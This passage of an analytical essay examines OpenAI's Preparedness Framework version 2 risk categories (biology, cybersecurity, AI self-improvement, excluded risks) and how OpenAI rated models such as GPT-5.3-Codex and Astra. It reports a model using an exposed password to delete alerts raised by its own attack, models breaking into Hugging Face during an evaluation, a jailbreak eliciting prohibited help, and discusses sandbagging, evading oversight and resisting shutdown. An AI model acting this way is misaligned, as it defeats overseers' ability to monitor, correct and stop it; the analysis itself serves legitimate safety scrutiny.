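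A critic can argue from these precautionary ratings that biology fails OpenAI's own "measurable" criterion. If the company still can't tell whether a model meaningfully helps a novice, more than a year after it first raised the question, then its evaluations don't "closely track" the danger. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons off the main list partly because it could not fully study them, and it seems to have been more lenient with biology.

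OpenAI answers in its governance document of May 2026 that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, even though a high score doesn't establish that it has. When OpenAI can't rule this out, it treats the model as having reached the threshold. On this view, the rating is a decision about how to act under uncertainty, and waiting for proof would mean releasing the model without the safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization that also works on biological threats, praises OpenAI in *Risky Business* for rating ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence and recommends the practice to other developers. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of version 2, also wants a model suspected of reaching High to count as High.

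OpenAI has the stronger argument on the wording, because the criterion requires only that OpenAI "can construct or adopt" suitable tests. Hong and colleagues showed that researchers can measure what novices do with a model in a real laboratory. But the critic is right about the automated tests, which measure a model's knowledge. The trial gives good reason to doubt that this knowledge predicts what a novice can do with the model. OpenAI wants its evaluations to have both high precision and high recall, but here it has accepted possible false alarms in order to avoid misses.

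If a model is wrongly treated as dangerous, it may refuse scientists' legitimate questions, which is why OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 to organizations it has approved. That harm is small compared with the harm from missing a dangerous model, so the precaution seems justified while the evidence is this limited.

The harder problem is that the tests are becoming less able even to rule out High. Once every new model passes a test, that test can no longer show that a model is below High, and OpenAI thinks this may already be true of two of the three tests that Astra passed. If it retires both, one pass and one fail will remain. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still has a separate group of evaluations for High, but only studies with real novices are likely to show whether the rating is correct. Such studies are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six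 months after the last session, and by then newer models had replaced the ones they tested.

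## Cybersecurity: more of an existing harm, and harm that can be repaired

OpenAI struggles to measure how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because it can't let people make one to find out. Cybersecurity is easier to test, because OpenAI can ask a model to break into a computer set up for the purpose and see whether it succeeds. But cybersecurity may not meet some of the other criteria. People attacked computer systems for decades without AI, so more attacks are not obviously a new outcome, and victims can often repair the damage.

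### The two thresholds

In version 2, OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter to a real attacker.

A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days in many "hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, and a hardened system has extra protection against attack. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

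At the High capability threshold, OpenAI mainly fears more attacks. It writes that automation could scale "the volume of existing cyberattacks" and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. At the Critical threshold, it fears that someone acting alone could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Under High, OpenAI also warns that an autonomous model might bypass the controls on it, which could leave OpenAI unable to manage any of the other risks. But such a bypass injures nobody directly, and OpenAI leaves other dangers of that kind in the Research Categories. This makes it a poor reason for tracking cybersecurity, so the case has to rest on the cyberattacks themselves.

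### When more attacks count as a new outcome

An increase in an existing harm can count as net new only if the harm's scale, its cost or the people causing it have changed. OpenAI relies on all three changes. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, argues that AI is changing the "speed, scale, and economics of cybersecurity". The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a programming model, describes a threat model in which AI eases shortages of people, time and money.

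Suppose, for example, that a campaign against one company costs the attackers $1 million in wages and does $50 million of damage. Doing $200 billion of damage would take 4,000 such campaigns and cost $4 billion. If a model did nearly all the work for $10,000 a campaign, the total would fall to $40 million, which a large criminal group might have. Each campaign would be a familiar kind of crime, but nobody in 2021 could have done so much damage for so little money.

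The threat model in the system card is narrower than the risk in version 2. It covers sustained campaigns for espionage, coercion, disruption or large financial gain, often using custom tools. OpenAI distinguishes these from "conventional cyber abuse", which includes phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) and opportunistic ransomware (locking a victim's files and demanding payment). Yet these crude attacks are already common and would be among the easiest to multiply.

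The two documents are consistent if the "existing cyberattacks" in version 2 are mainly the sophisticated ones. This reading also makes the risk more clearly net new, because small groups could run campaigns that used to need a large, skilled team. But it leaves out a large increase in ordinary fraud and extortion, which might do as much damage in total.

### How far real attacks fall short of severe harm

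NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017, is usually considered the costliest cyberattack on record. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. Version 2 requires hundreds of billions, and reaching even $200 billion would take about twenty attacks of that size. The estimate is rough, but NotPetya would fall far short even if the true figure were double. It would easily exceed the $1 billion threshold in California's law and in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

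No known cyberattack has killed thousands of people either, but the category can still meet the "severe" criterion, which requires a plausible threat model, not a precedent. An attack that shut down power or payments across several countries could plausibly cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In version 2, OpenAI warns of millions of deaths in the biology category but doesn't estimate the losses from any such cyberattack.

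OpenAI confuses the matter by referring in the system card to its analysis of unnamed "prior cybersecurity incidents involving severe harm". It probably used "severe harm" loosely, because incidents that met version 2's definition would have had to be far worse than NotPetya. The stricter meaning would also weaken the case for "net new", because it would imply that people had already caused harm on that scale without frontier AI.

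### Harm that can be repaired

After many attacks, engineers can fix the flaw, restore files from backups and restart systems. Cybersecurity therefore meets the fifth criterion mostly through its "instantaneous" half. A hospital that loses its computers has to turn patients away at once, even if the computers are working again within a week. OpenAI doesn't make this argument in version 2.

Some harms from cyberattacks can't be repaired. A thief who steals a military secret will still know it after the theft is discovered, and the damage might appear years later. An attack on industrial equipment could kill people. These are also reasons to track cybersecurity, but they concern espionage and sabotage more than the general increase in attacks that OpenAI describes at its High threshold.

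Cybersecurity fits the criteria least well when one risk has to meet all five together. In the invented example, the damage reaches $200 billion only if all 4,000 campaigns count as one outcome. If they all take place in one weekend, the harm is immediate and nobody has time to respond. But if they are spread over two years, most of the harm comes gradually, and defenders can learn from the first hundred campaigns and block many of the rest. Counting the campaigns together makes the harm severe and net new, but it can also make the harm too slow to qualify.

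OpenAI's best reply is that automation removes the delay. A human team can run only a few campaigns at once, but an attacker can run as many copies of a model as they can pay for. This reply is persuasive when the attacker has a lot of computing power or when thousands of organizations share the same flaw. It is less persuasive for attacks that have to be adapted to each victim and depend on weeks of patient work inside a network.

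The Critical risk meets the criteria more easily, since one attack on an industrial system could be sudden and severe by itself. Its novelty still depends partly on who carries out the attack. Well-funded state hacking units have found zero-days in hardened systems before, but a single person using a model to do so would be new.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High threshold in cybersecurity, but expected its models to cross it soon. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, as it had with ChatGPT agent in biology.

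OpenAI had studied past attacks and concluded that each required three skills. The attackers had to find advanced flaws that they could use in practice, carry an attack through from start to finish, and perform consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid notice. OpenAI matched each skill with a test:

- Professional hacking puzzles test whether a model can find and exploit flaws.
- A set of real flaws in web applications tests consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent, against 87 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
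- Simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, test whole attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, and its predecessor completed 8.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all three. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. A model can pass a range scenario without succeeding reliably, because it needs only one success in 16 attempts. With a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt, it would pass more than half the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56 percent). GPT-5.3-Codex still failed the hardest scenario on evading defenses, and it solved none of the long attack scenarios in a separate test by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models.

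The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a way around the safeguards in about ten hours. A single message got the model to give prohibited help on 78 percent of the requests in a test set, with up to 200 tries per request. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it monitors accounts and can ban users who get past the model's refusals.

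This first High rating also exposed a problem in version 2, which calls for safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of models at High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously for long periods.

Version 2 is ambiguous because it mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk but not in the requirement itself. But OpenAI chose the weaker reading just when the stronger one would have taken effect. It admitted that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate under the stronger reading, because the monitors reviewed activity only after it happened. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it could not reliably tell when that condition was met. Five months later, other OpenAI models broke into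 Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

### What a simulated attack shows

The UK AI Security Institute also tests whether models can carry out a simulated attack on a computer network, which takes many steps in sequence. It reported 3 completed runs out of 10 in April 2026 and 6 out of 10 in May.

The rise is weak evidence of progress because there were so few runs. If the chance of success had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would still appear about 37 percent of the time. It matters more that models completed the attack at all. An attacker with many targets doesn't need a high success rate, since a 30 percent chance against each of 1,000 similar networks would mean about 300 break-ins.

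Around the same time, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached "a similar level of performance" to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on its cyber tests. Anthropic had initially released Mythos Preview only to selected industry partners because of its hacking ability, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, according to an Ars Technica report carried in Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). OpenAI rated none of its models Critical until September, so it evidently didn't consider that level of performance enough for the rating.

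Completing a simulated attack is good evidence that a model can plan, recover from mistakes and combine steps without human guidance. Isolated puzzles cannot test this, because each contains only one problem. The model also has to perform the attack, whereas OpenAI's tests for High capability in biology mostly measure whether a model knows how to do something.

Ranges are easier than real networks, though. OpenAI points out that its own ranges don't represent hardened targets, where defenders might notice and interrupt an attack. They also contain less of the clutter that builds up on computers in daily use, so a model can find the right path more easily. A model's success rate may be much lower against a company with a good security team, because each failed attempt could alert the team.

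Testers can also make mistakes that help a model. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found a password that the testers had accidentally exposed and used it to delete the alerts its own attack had set off. After OpenAI corrected the mistake, the model failed the scenario. The first result still has some value, because real administrators expose passwords too, but it measured something OpenAI hadn't meant to test.

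The largest gap is between breaking into a network and causing severe harm. Ranges track the break-in closely, since a completed run shows that a model could take over one network of a certain kind. OpenAI has to estimate the rest, including how many real organizations have similar networks, how many the model could attack before defenders reacted, and how much damage an attacker would do once inside. If the damage per victim is $50 million, it would take 4,000 victims to reach $200 billion.

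### The evidence for calling Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. This was a firmer claim than it had made about GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had only treated as High.

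OpenAI had retired two of its tests for High because models had become too good at them. It used harder tests for Astra. OpenAI and Irregular both found a large improvement over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working out how programs operate without their source code (best of four tries) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Exploiting flaws in software of the kind used to contain models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
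| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular: long attack scenarios | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one from memory. OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 more recently published flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and discovered two flaws that nobody had reported.

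The strongest evidence came from attacks on two widely used, hardened products (a web browser and the core of an operating system). OpenAI gave Astra the source code, access to the web and up to 64 additional agents to share the work. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the released version's defenses, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. These results come close to the wording of the first Critical condition, because Astra found unknown flaws in real, hardened products and exploited them without human guidance.

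OpenAI describes only two such targets, which isn't enough to show whether Astra can do this in "many" critical systems. Irregular also found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases with Astra's help, which widens the range of systems. But Irregular saw no successful attack on "fully hardened" targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's set.

Irregular's finding and OpenAI's could both be right. "Fully hardened" may be a higher standard than the "hardened" in OpenAI's threshold, or Astra may have had more help in OpenAI's tests. Irregular, for instance, tested it without access to the public internet. The Critical rating looks reasonable given how small the remaining gap was and how much harm a mistake could do, but it was a judgment call, and someone who read "many" and "hardened" more strictly could have kept Astra at High.

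### The promise to halt development

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that if a model reached Critical in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Its response in August and September 2026 was more selective.

| Date | What OpenAI did or reported |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements |
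| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold; some Astra training and testing continued |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI never reported stopping all development of Astra. It describes the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, so the pause was not simply the promised halt. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), however, connects the pause with both the incident and the early evidence about Astra.

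OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise. The halt applies only when a model has reached Critical and OpenAI has not yet specified the safeguards. By the time it designated Astra on 1 September, it had set stricter requirements and applied them to the large run it restarted. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, isolated its work more strictly, monitored all tool use and required new versions to pass behavioral tests before staff could use them. The public version also refused 91.5 percent of a set of disguised requests for harmful cyber help, up from 59 percent for Sol.

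The argument depends heavily on the date of the designation. If OpenAI had applied the same precautionary rule to Critical as it did to High, the halt would have begun on 7 August, when OpenAI was still defining the new requirements and moving work into safer environments. Instead, it let Astra work continue wherever the controls were already good enough. That may have been a sensible way to reduce the danger, since safety research also required access to the model, but it was less than version 2 led readers to expect.

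OpenAI also described its measures without writing them into the framework as a Critical standard, so outsiders could not check them against a rule set in advance. It had expected, but not promised, to update the framework first. Without that update, the only published test when OpenAI decided that Astra was safe enough to release was whether its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

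OpenAI first offered Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports that the safeguards on the general version could mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI's later paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would apply whether or not a model had reached Critical, so a company could not avoid it by delaying the designation.

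## AI self-improvement: a risk that works through other risks

OpenAI defines AI self-improvement, the third Tracked Category, as a system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Unlike a biological weapon or a cyberattack, this acceleration does not harm people directly. If researchers used a model to finish a year's work in ten weeks, the danger would come from what the resulting models could do and from how little time people would have to prepare for them.

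### Why OpenAI split up model autonomy

OpenAI gives two reasons for separating self-improvement from the rest of the beta's model autonomy category. Self-improvement creates its own kind of risk, which OpenAI calls a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities", and it needs different tests. Both reasons make sense, because a model that only suggests better training methods when asked could speed up research a great deal without acting independently, and a single autonomy score might not reflect that risk.

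### Three criteria named, one of them hedged

OpenAI calls the risk "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable". "Net new" is the easiest to defend. Companies could always speed up their research by hiring people and buying computers, but it is hard to see how that could have made progress five times faster, the speed OpenAI associates with its Critical threshold.

The case that AI self-improvement meets the "plausible" criterion is less complete. The criterion requires a causal pathway to a severe harm. OpenAI can trace that pathway as far as faster AI development, since better models help researchers build still better models sooner, but it describes what follows as "hard-to-predict".

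An acceleration that builds up over months isn't instantaneous, so the risk can meet the last criterion only by being irremediable. The obvious remedy is to stop training, as OpenAI did for some models in August 2026. The harm is irremediable only if people notice the acceleration too late or can no longer stop it. OpenAI acknowledges this with the word "potentially", but the criterion itself isn't qualified this way.

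Stopping work on one model may also do less than it seems, because a company can keep its research going on others. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how its researchers use AI, shows that in the following week the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2 percent in the training work the company analyzed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss.

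On whether the risk is "measurable", version 2 says only that the tests for self-improvement are distinct from those for the other kinds of autonomy. Distinct tests can still track the danger badly. There is also some tension between calling a risk measurable and calling it "hard-to-track". OpenAI could reply that it can measure a model's research skills even if the acceleration they cause is hard to follow, but the criterion requires those skills to "closely track" the potential for severe harm.

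On whether AI self-improvement meets the "severe" criterion, OpenAI refers to "severely harmful consequences" and to losing control of the AI system, but it gives no scenario large enough to meet its own definition of severe harm. Two kinds of scenario could meet that definition. In the first, faster research produces a model that can help make a new biological weapon before anyone has built safeguards for it, but the deaths would come from a danger that OpenAI already tracks. In the second, a model escapes human control. This scenario depends on abilities such as replication, whose threat models OpenAI considers too immature for the main list.

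### Whether an indirect risk belongs on the list

OpenAI keeps some capabilities in the Research Categories because they "do not cause direct risks themselves". That description fits sandbagging, but it also fits self-improvement, which OpenAI does track. OpenAI fears that at the Critical threshold, new capabilities and risks would appear so fast that its "current oversight practices are insufficient".

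OpenAI can answer that none of the five criteria requires a direct harm, because the causal pathway they require can pass through other capabilities. On this reading, the remark about direct risks describes capabilities that have already failed the criteria and isn't an extra reason to exclude them. But this answer depends on sandbagging failing a criterion that self-improvement meets, and OpenAI doesn't say which one.

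There is a good case for treating self-improvement differently from a risk like sandbagging, which can hide a dangerous ability but doesn't create one. Self-improvement could speed up development so much that OpenAI can't build safeguards in time. Suppose OpenAI needs ten weeks to build and test the safeguards for each new generation of models. It can keep up if a generation takes 20 weeks to develop, but if a generation takes four weeks, it falls another six weeks behind each time. The delay would affect every Tracked Category at once, as well as dangers that nobody has yet named. Tracking self-improvement is therefore the closest thing in version 2 to the beta's search for "unknown unknowns".

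OpenAI also argues that the preparations will take a long time. It expects to need large investments in safety research, operations and security by the time a model reaches Critical, and it wants to use the High threshold as an early warning so that it can make them in time. Research Categories have no thresholds, so OpenAI would not get this warning if self-improvement were a Research Category.

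The argument about time depends on safety work staying slow while other research speeds up. If AI also made safety work five times faster, the ten weeks in the example would shrink to two and OpenAI would keep up. OpenAI hopes for something like this, since an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, but writes that it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace. Its experience with Astra supports this caution. According to OpenAI, Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding faults in research experiments, but harder to monitor.

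Critics can still argue that OpenAI tracks only part of the danger. Faster research by itself gives the company more capable models that it can still switch off. It would lose control only if a model evaded oversight or resisted being shut down, and those abilities are in the Research Categories. A model that hid a Critical ability in biology during testing would also be dangerous, even if OpenAI had developed it slowly.

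The inconsistency seems real, but it is a better reason to move some of the other capabilities onto the main list than to remove self-improvement. OpenAI's best defense is probably that in 2025 it had usable tests of research skill but no equally good tests for deception. If that was the deciding factor, whether a harm is direct played no part in the decision.

### What High and Critical require

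A model reaches High if its effect, compared with how OpenAI researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". The "net new" criterion uses an earlier baseline, the tools of 2021. Researchers already had AI coding tools in 2024, so only improvement since then counts towards High.

The only specific requirement OpenAI sets at High in self-improvement is strong security, which would make it harder for someone to steal the model and use it to speed up their own research. This is an odd choice, because the acceleration OpenAI worries about would happen inside the company, perhaps long before release. At High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use, but it has no such requirement for self-improvement. It has since reduced this gap, reporting in November 2026 that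 a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release.

Critical means that a model is capable of "recursively self improving", which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two signs is enough:

- The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.
- The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The pace must last for several months.

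OpenAI gives "just 4 weeks" as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024 (4 × 5). If "several months" means three, or about 13 weeks, OpenAI would complete three generations, which would have taken 60 weeks at the 2024 pace. If it means six months, OpenAI would complete six generations, which would have taken 120 weeks.

The indicator lags because OpenAI can confirm a sustained pace only afterward, when it would have models at least three generations beyond the one it started with. OpenAI promises to halt development at Critical, but by then much of the acceleration that the halt was meant to prevent would have already happened. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it would recognize a superhuman research scientist.

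The lagging indicator is also less exact than its numbers make it look. OpenAI doesn't define when a generation begins and ends, or how large an improvement has to be to count as one. The model must be the cause of the faster progress, so if OpenAI bought far more computing power while its staff were using more AI, it would have to work out how much of the gain came from each.

The two signs also need not appear together. Suppose that 12 of the 20 weeks in a generation go to training runs and experiments that AI cannot shorten. Even if AI did all the human work instantly, the next generation would still take 12 weeks rather than the four that a fivefold acceleration requires. So a superhuman research scientist might exist without that acceleration, and under version 2 OpenAI would still have to halt.

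### How OpenAI tests research ability

Astra's system card, published on 3 September 2026, reports five tests for this category. OpenAI introduced the set with GPT-5.6 Sol, after models had become too good at one older test and reviewers had found unsolvable problems in another.

The test closest to OpenAI's real work contains 41 bugs from the company's own research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 percent, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was higher than Sol's score but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High.

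The result is hard to compare with a mid-career engineer's ability. OpenAI chose bugs that its researchers had already solved, so its staff as a group score 100 percent by definition. A single engineer who had to fix all 41 bugs, including those in unfamiliar projects, would probably score lower. With only 41 bugs, each additional one fixed raises the score by more than two percentage points.

The other four tests cover narrower kinds of engineering:

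- writing fast, low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
- reducing the time it takes to train a small language model on one processor
- improving an existing small model within five hours
- solving 72 machine learning problems of the kind set in public competitions

OpenAI mentions no threshold for High when it discusses these four tests. It describes Astra as strong on the hardware test and better than Sol at training a small model, but warns that the small-model result doesn't show an ability to plan and run training at the largest scale. The High threshold is defined by how much faster OpenAI's research becomes when its staff use the model, and none of the tests measures that.

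OpenAI concluded that Astra did not reach High in self-improvement. It doesn't say whether it considered a precautionary High rating, though in biology passing three of four tests had been enough for one.

### The automated research intern

Three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that Sam Altman had set this goal in October 2025, along with the more ambitious goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

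OpenAI did not say how the intern relates to the High threshold. The figures it published allow a rough comparison.

| Part of the High threshold | What OpenAI reported in September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| An assistant for "every OpenAI researcher" | The median researcher used agents daily, at a cost of more than $600 a day at public prices; the 90th-percentile user spent more than $7,000 |
| As good as a "mid-career research engineer" | Agents could do some tasks lasting a few days, but more than half of their successful 4–8 hour tasks needed at least one human intervention |
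| An improvement on 2024 | Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since records began in January 2025, though computing power also grew |

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in the research organization. If an agent workday were worth a third of a mid-career engineer's, the agents would add about one engineer per researcher, which is close to the High threshold. If it were worth a tenth, they would add less than a third of an engineer. OpenAI doesn't publish an estimate of what an agent workday is worth. eWeek points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to its agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

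The need for human intervention doesn't rule out High capability, because a human assistant also asks questions and needs correcting. Uneven use is a bigger obstacle, because at least half of OpenAI's researchers use AI far less than the heaviest users do. An average of one extra engineer per researcher would therefore not mean that every researcher had one. These figures also count people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers.

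OpenAI also reports that fewer researchers now ask for help in one of its main technical support channels, and that one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. People still set the research priorities, however, and high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents produce. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI model.

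The evidence puts the intern near the High threshold but doesn't show that it has crossed it. A precautionary rating would be easy to defend and would add little to OpenAI's obligations, because the main specific requirement is security that Astra already needs for its biology and cybersecurity ratings. By giving that rating, OpenAI would also be telling the public that it thinks self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, which is how version 2 describes the milestone.

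OpenAI's leaders take that possibility seriously. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published a separate essay alongside the intern announcement. In it, he described new dangers from the acceleration, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

OpenAI also reports that the agents' success rates on researchers' tasks "generally increased" between January and July, at several levels of difficulty. A steady rise doesn't show that progress is accelerating, which would require the rate of improvement to increase too.

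### Whether faster research feeds on itself

An AI system can make researchers more productive without setting off a runaway process, because improvements may become harder to find as fast as the tools for finding them get better. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out which effect is stronger. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that would continue even if a company stopped adding people and computers.

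Their central loop has two links. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. In a simplified form, the acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

*return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1*

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort to improve them have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The remaining quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

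When algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, models gain about seven points on the index (6.5 × ln 3). If each point adds 15 percent to research effort, those seven points nearly triple it, which is roughly enough to triple efficiency again the next year. If each point adds only 9 percent, research effort grows by a factor of about 1.8, and progress slows unless the company adds people or computers.

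Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the current gain is 9 percent per point. They base this on a survey in which engineers at Anthropic said that AI made them four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points between two Claude models released more than a year apart. To reach 15 percent per point, the total gain would have to be more than ninefold (1.15¹⁶ ≈ 9.4). They think even fourfold is very likely too high, and a separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4 percent per point.

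On these numbers, self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but the calculation is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues write that they have almost no evidence on how much a more capable model adds to research effort. They also believe the effect is growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. OpenAI, for example, reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

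Other factors could slow the process. Better algorithms may keep requiring larger training runs and experiments, or more data. Local opposition has already led developers to cancel data centers. AI may also improve mainly at tasks that computers can check automatically, such as optimizing code, and remain poor at finding major new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, progress is more likely to speed up in such narrow abilities than broadly.

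Their condition also differs from OpenAI's Critical threshold. A company could keep up a fivefold pace for months by adding computers along with its AI researchers, and so meet the lagging indicator without a self-sustaining process. A self-sustaining process could also begin at a pace only slightly faster than 2024's, and the lagging indicator would miss its early stages. OpenAI's threshold is a reasonable limit on speed, since people need time to build safeguards whatever is driving the progress, but it would not show whether the process was likely to keep accelerating.

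The study also bears on whether self-improvement is "measurable". The quantity that would best show an approaching acceleration has the least evidence behind it, and AI companies hold much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how they divide their research spending and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. OpenAI's September figures on agent use are a start, but they mostly measure activity, and OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't match them.

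OpenAI has since published a measure of progress, the record over time of its models' perplexity, which reflects how well they predict text. It reports the decision in *People must remain in control of the future*, its November 2026 proposal for limits on superintelligence. ANews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to another essay by Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on shared measures of progress. Such a record could help outsiders check the lagging indicator by showing whether improvements that once took 20 weeks now take four. They could not tell from it how much of the change AI had caused, and a model can get better at predicting text without improving as much at research.

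## The risks that did not pass: persuasion, nuclear weapons, autonomy and deception

OpenAI kept AI self-improvement on its main list even though it harms people only through other capabilities. It left six other risks off the list, several of which would also cause harm indirectly. OpenAI doesn't say which criterion any of the six fails, so readers have to infer it from the company's reasons, which are fairly detailed for nuclear weapons and very brief for deception.

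| Risk | OpenAI's reason | Criterion it suggests | Response listed in version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Does not fit the definition of severe harm; needs action by society | Severe, or possibly instantaneous or irremediable | None |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Secret knowledge and scarce materials | Measurable and plausible | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |
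| Long-range autonomy | Immature threat models | Severe or plausible | A safeguards report on misalignment |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Immature threat models | Severe or plausible | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | None of its own | Measurable or severe | Test in a way that defeats it, or assume a cautious upper estimate |
| Undermining safeguards | None of its own | Measurable or severe | Show that the safeguards work despite it |

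### Which criterion persuasion fails

Persuasion is the only one of the six that OpenAI dropped from the framework altogether. In the beta, a model would have reached the critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In version 2, OpenAI writes that the framework covers risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

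This wording suggests that persuasion failed the "severe" criterion, because OpenAI apparently doesn't expect manipulation to injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But OpenAI also writes that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and none of the five criteria concerns who is best placed to solve a problem. Preparing for a pandemic is also a job for governments, yet OpenAI tracks biological weapons and lists work on pandemic preparedness among its own responses.

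Mowshowitz thinks the fifth criterion is the only technical ground for excluding persuasion, because OpenAI seems to regard the harms of persuasion as ordinary and reversible. He objects that persuasion can prevent those harms from being remedied, because a manipulative system might already have won over the people who could stop it. A model at the beta's critical level could even convince people that it was not at that level.

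Mowshowitz's objection is convincing for a model that can persuade almost anyone, but much weaker for ordinary propaganda, which leaves many opponents, journalists and officials unpersuaded and able to respond. He believes the problem would start well below the critical level, but he doesn't say where.

OpenAI hasn't said which criterion persuasion failed to meet, so researchers don't know what evidence to look for. If it was "severe", a credible route from manipulation to mass casualties would be a reason to bring persuasion back. If it was "instantaneous or irremediable", researchers would have to show that people can't reverse the effects in time.

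### How experts reacted

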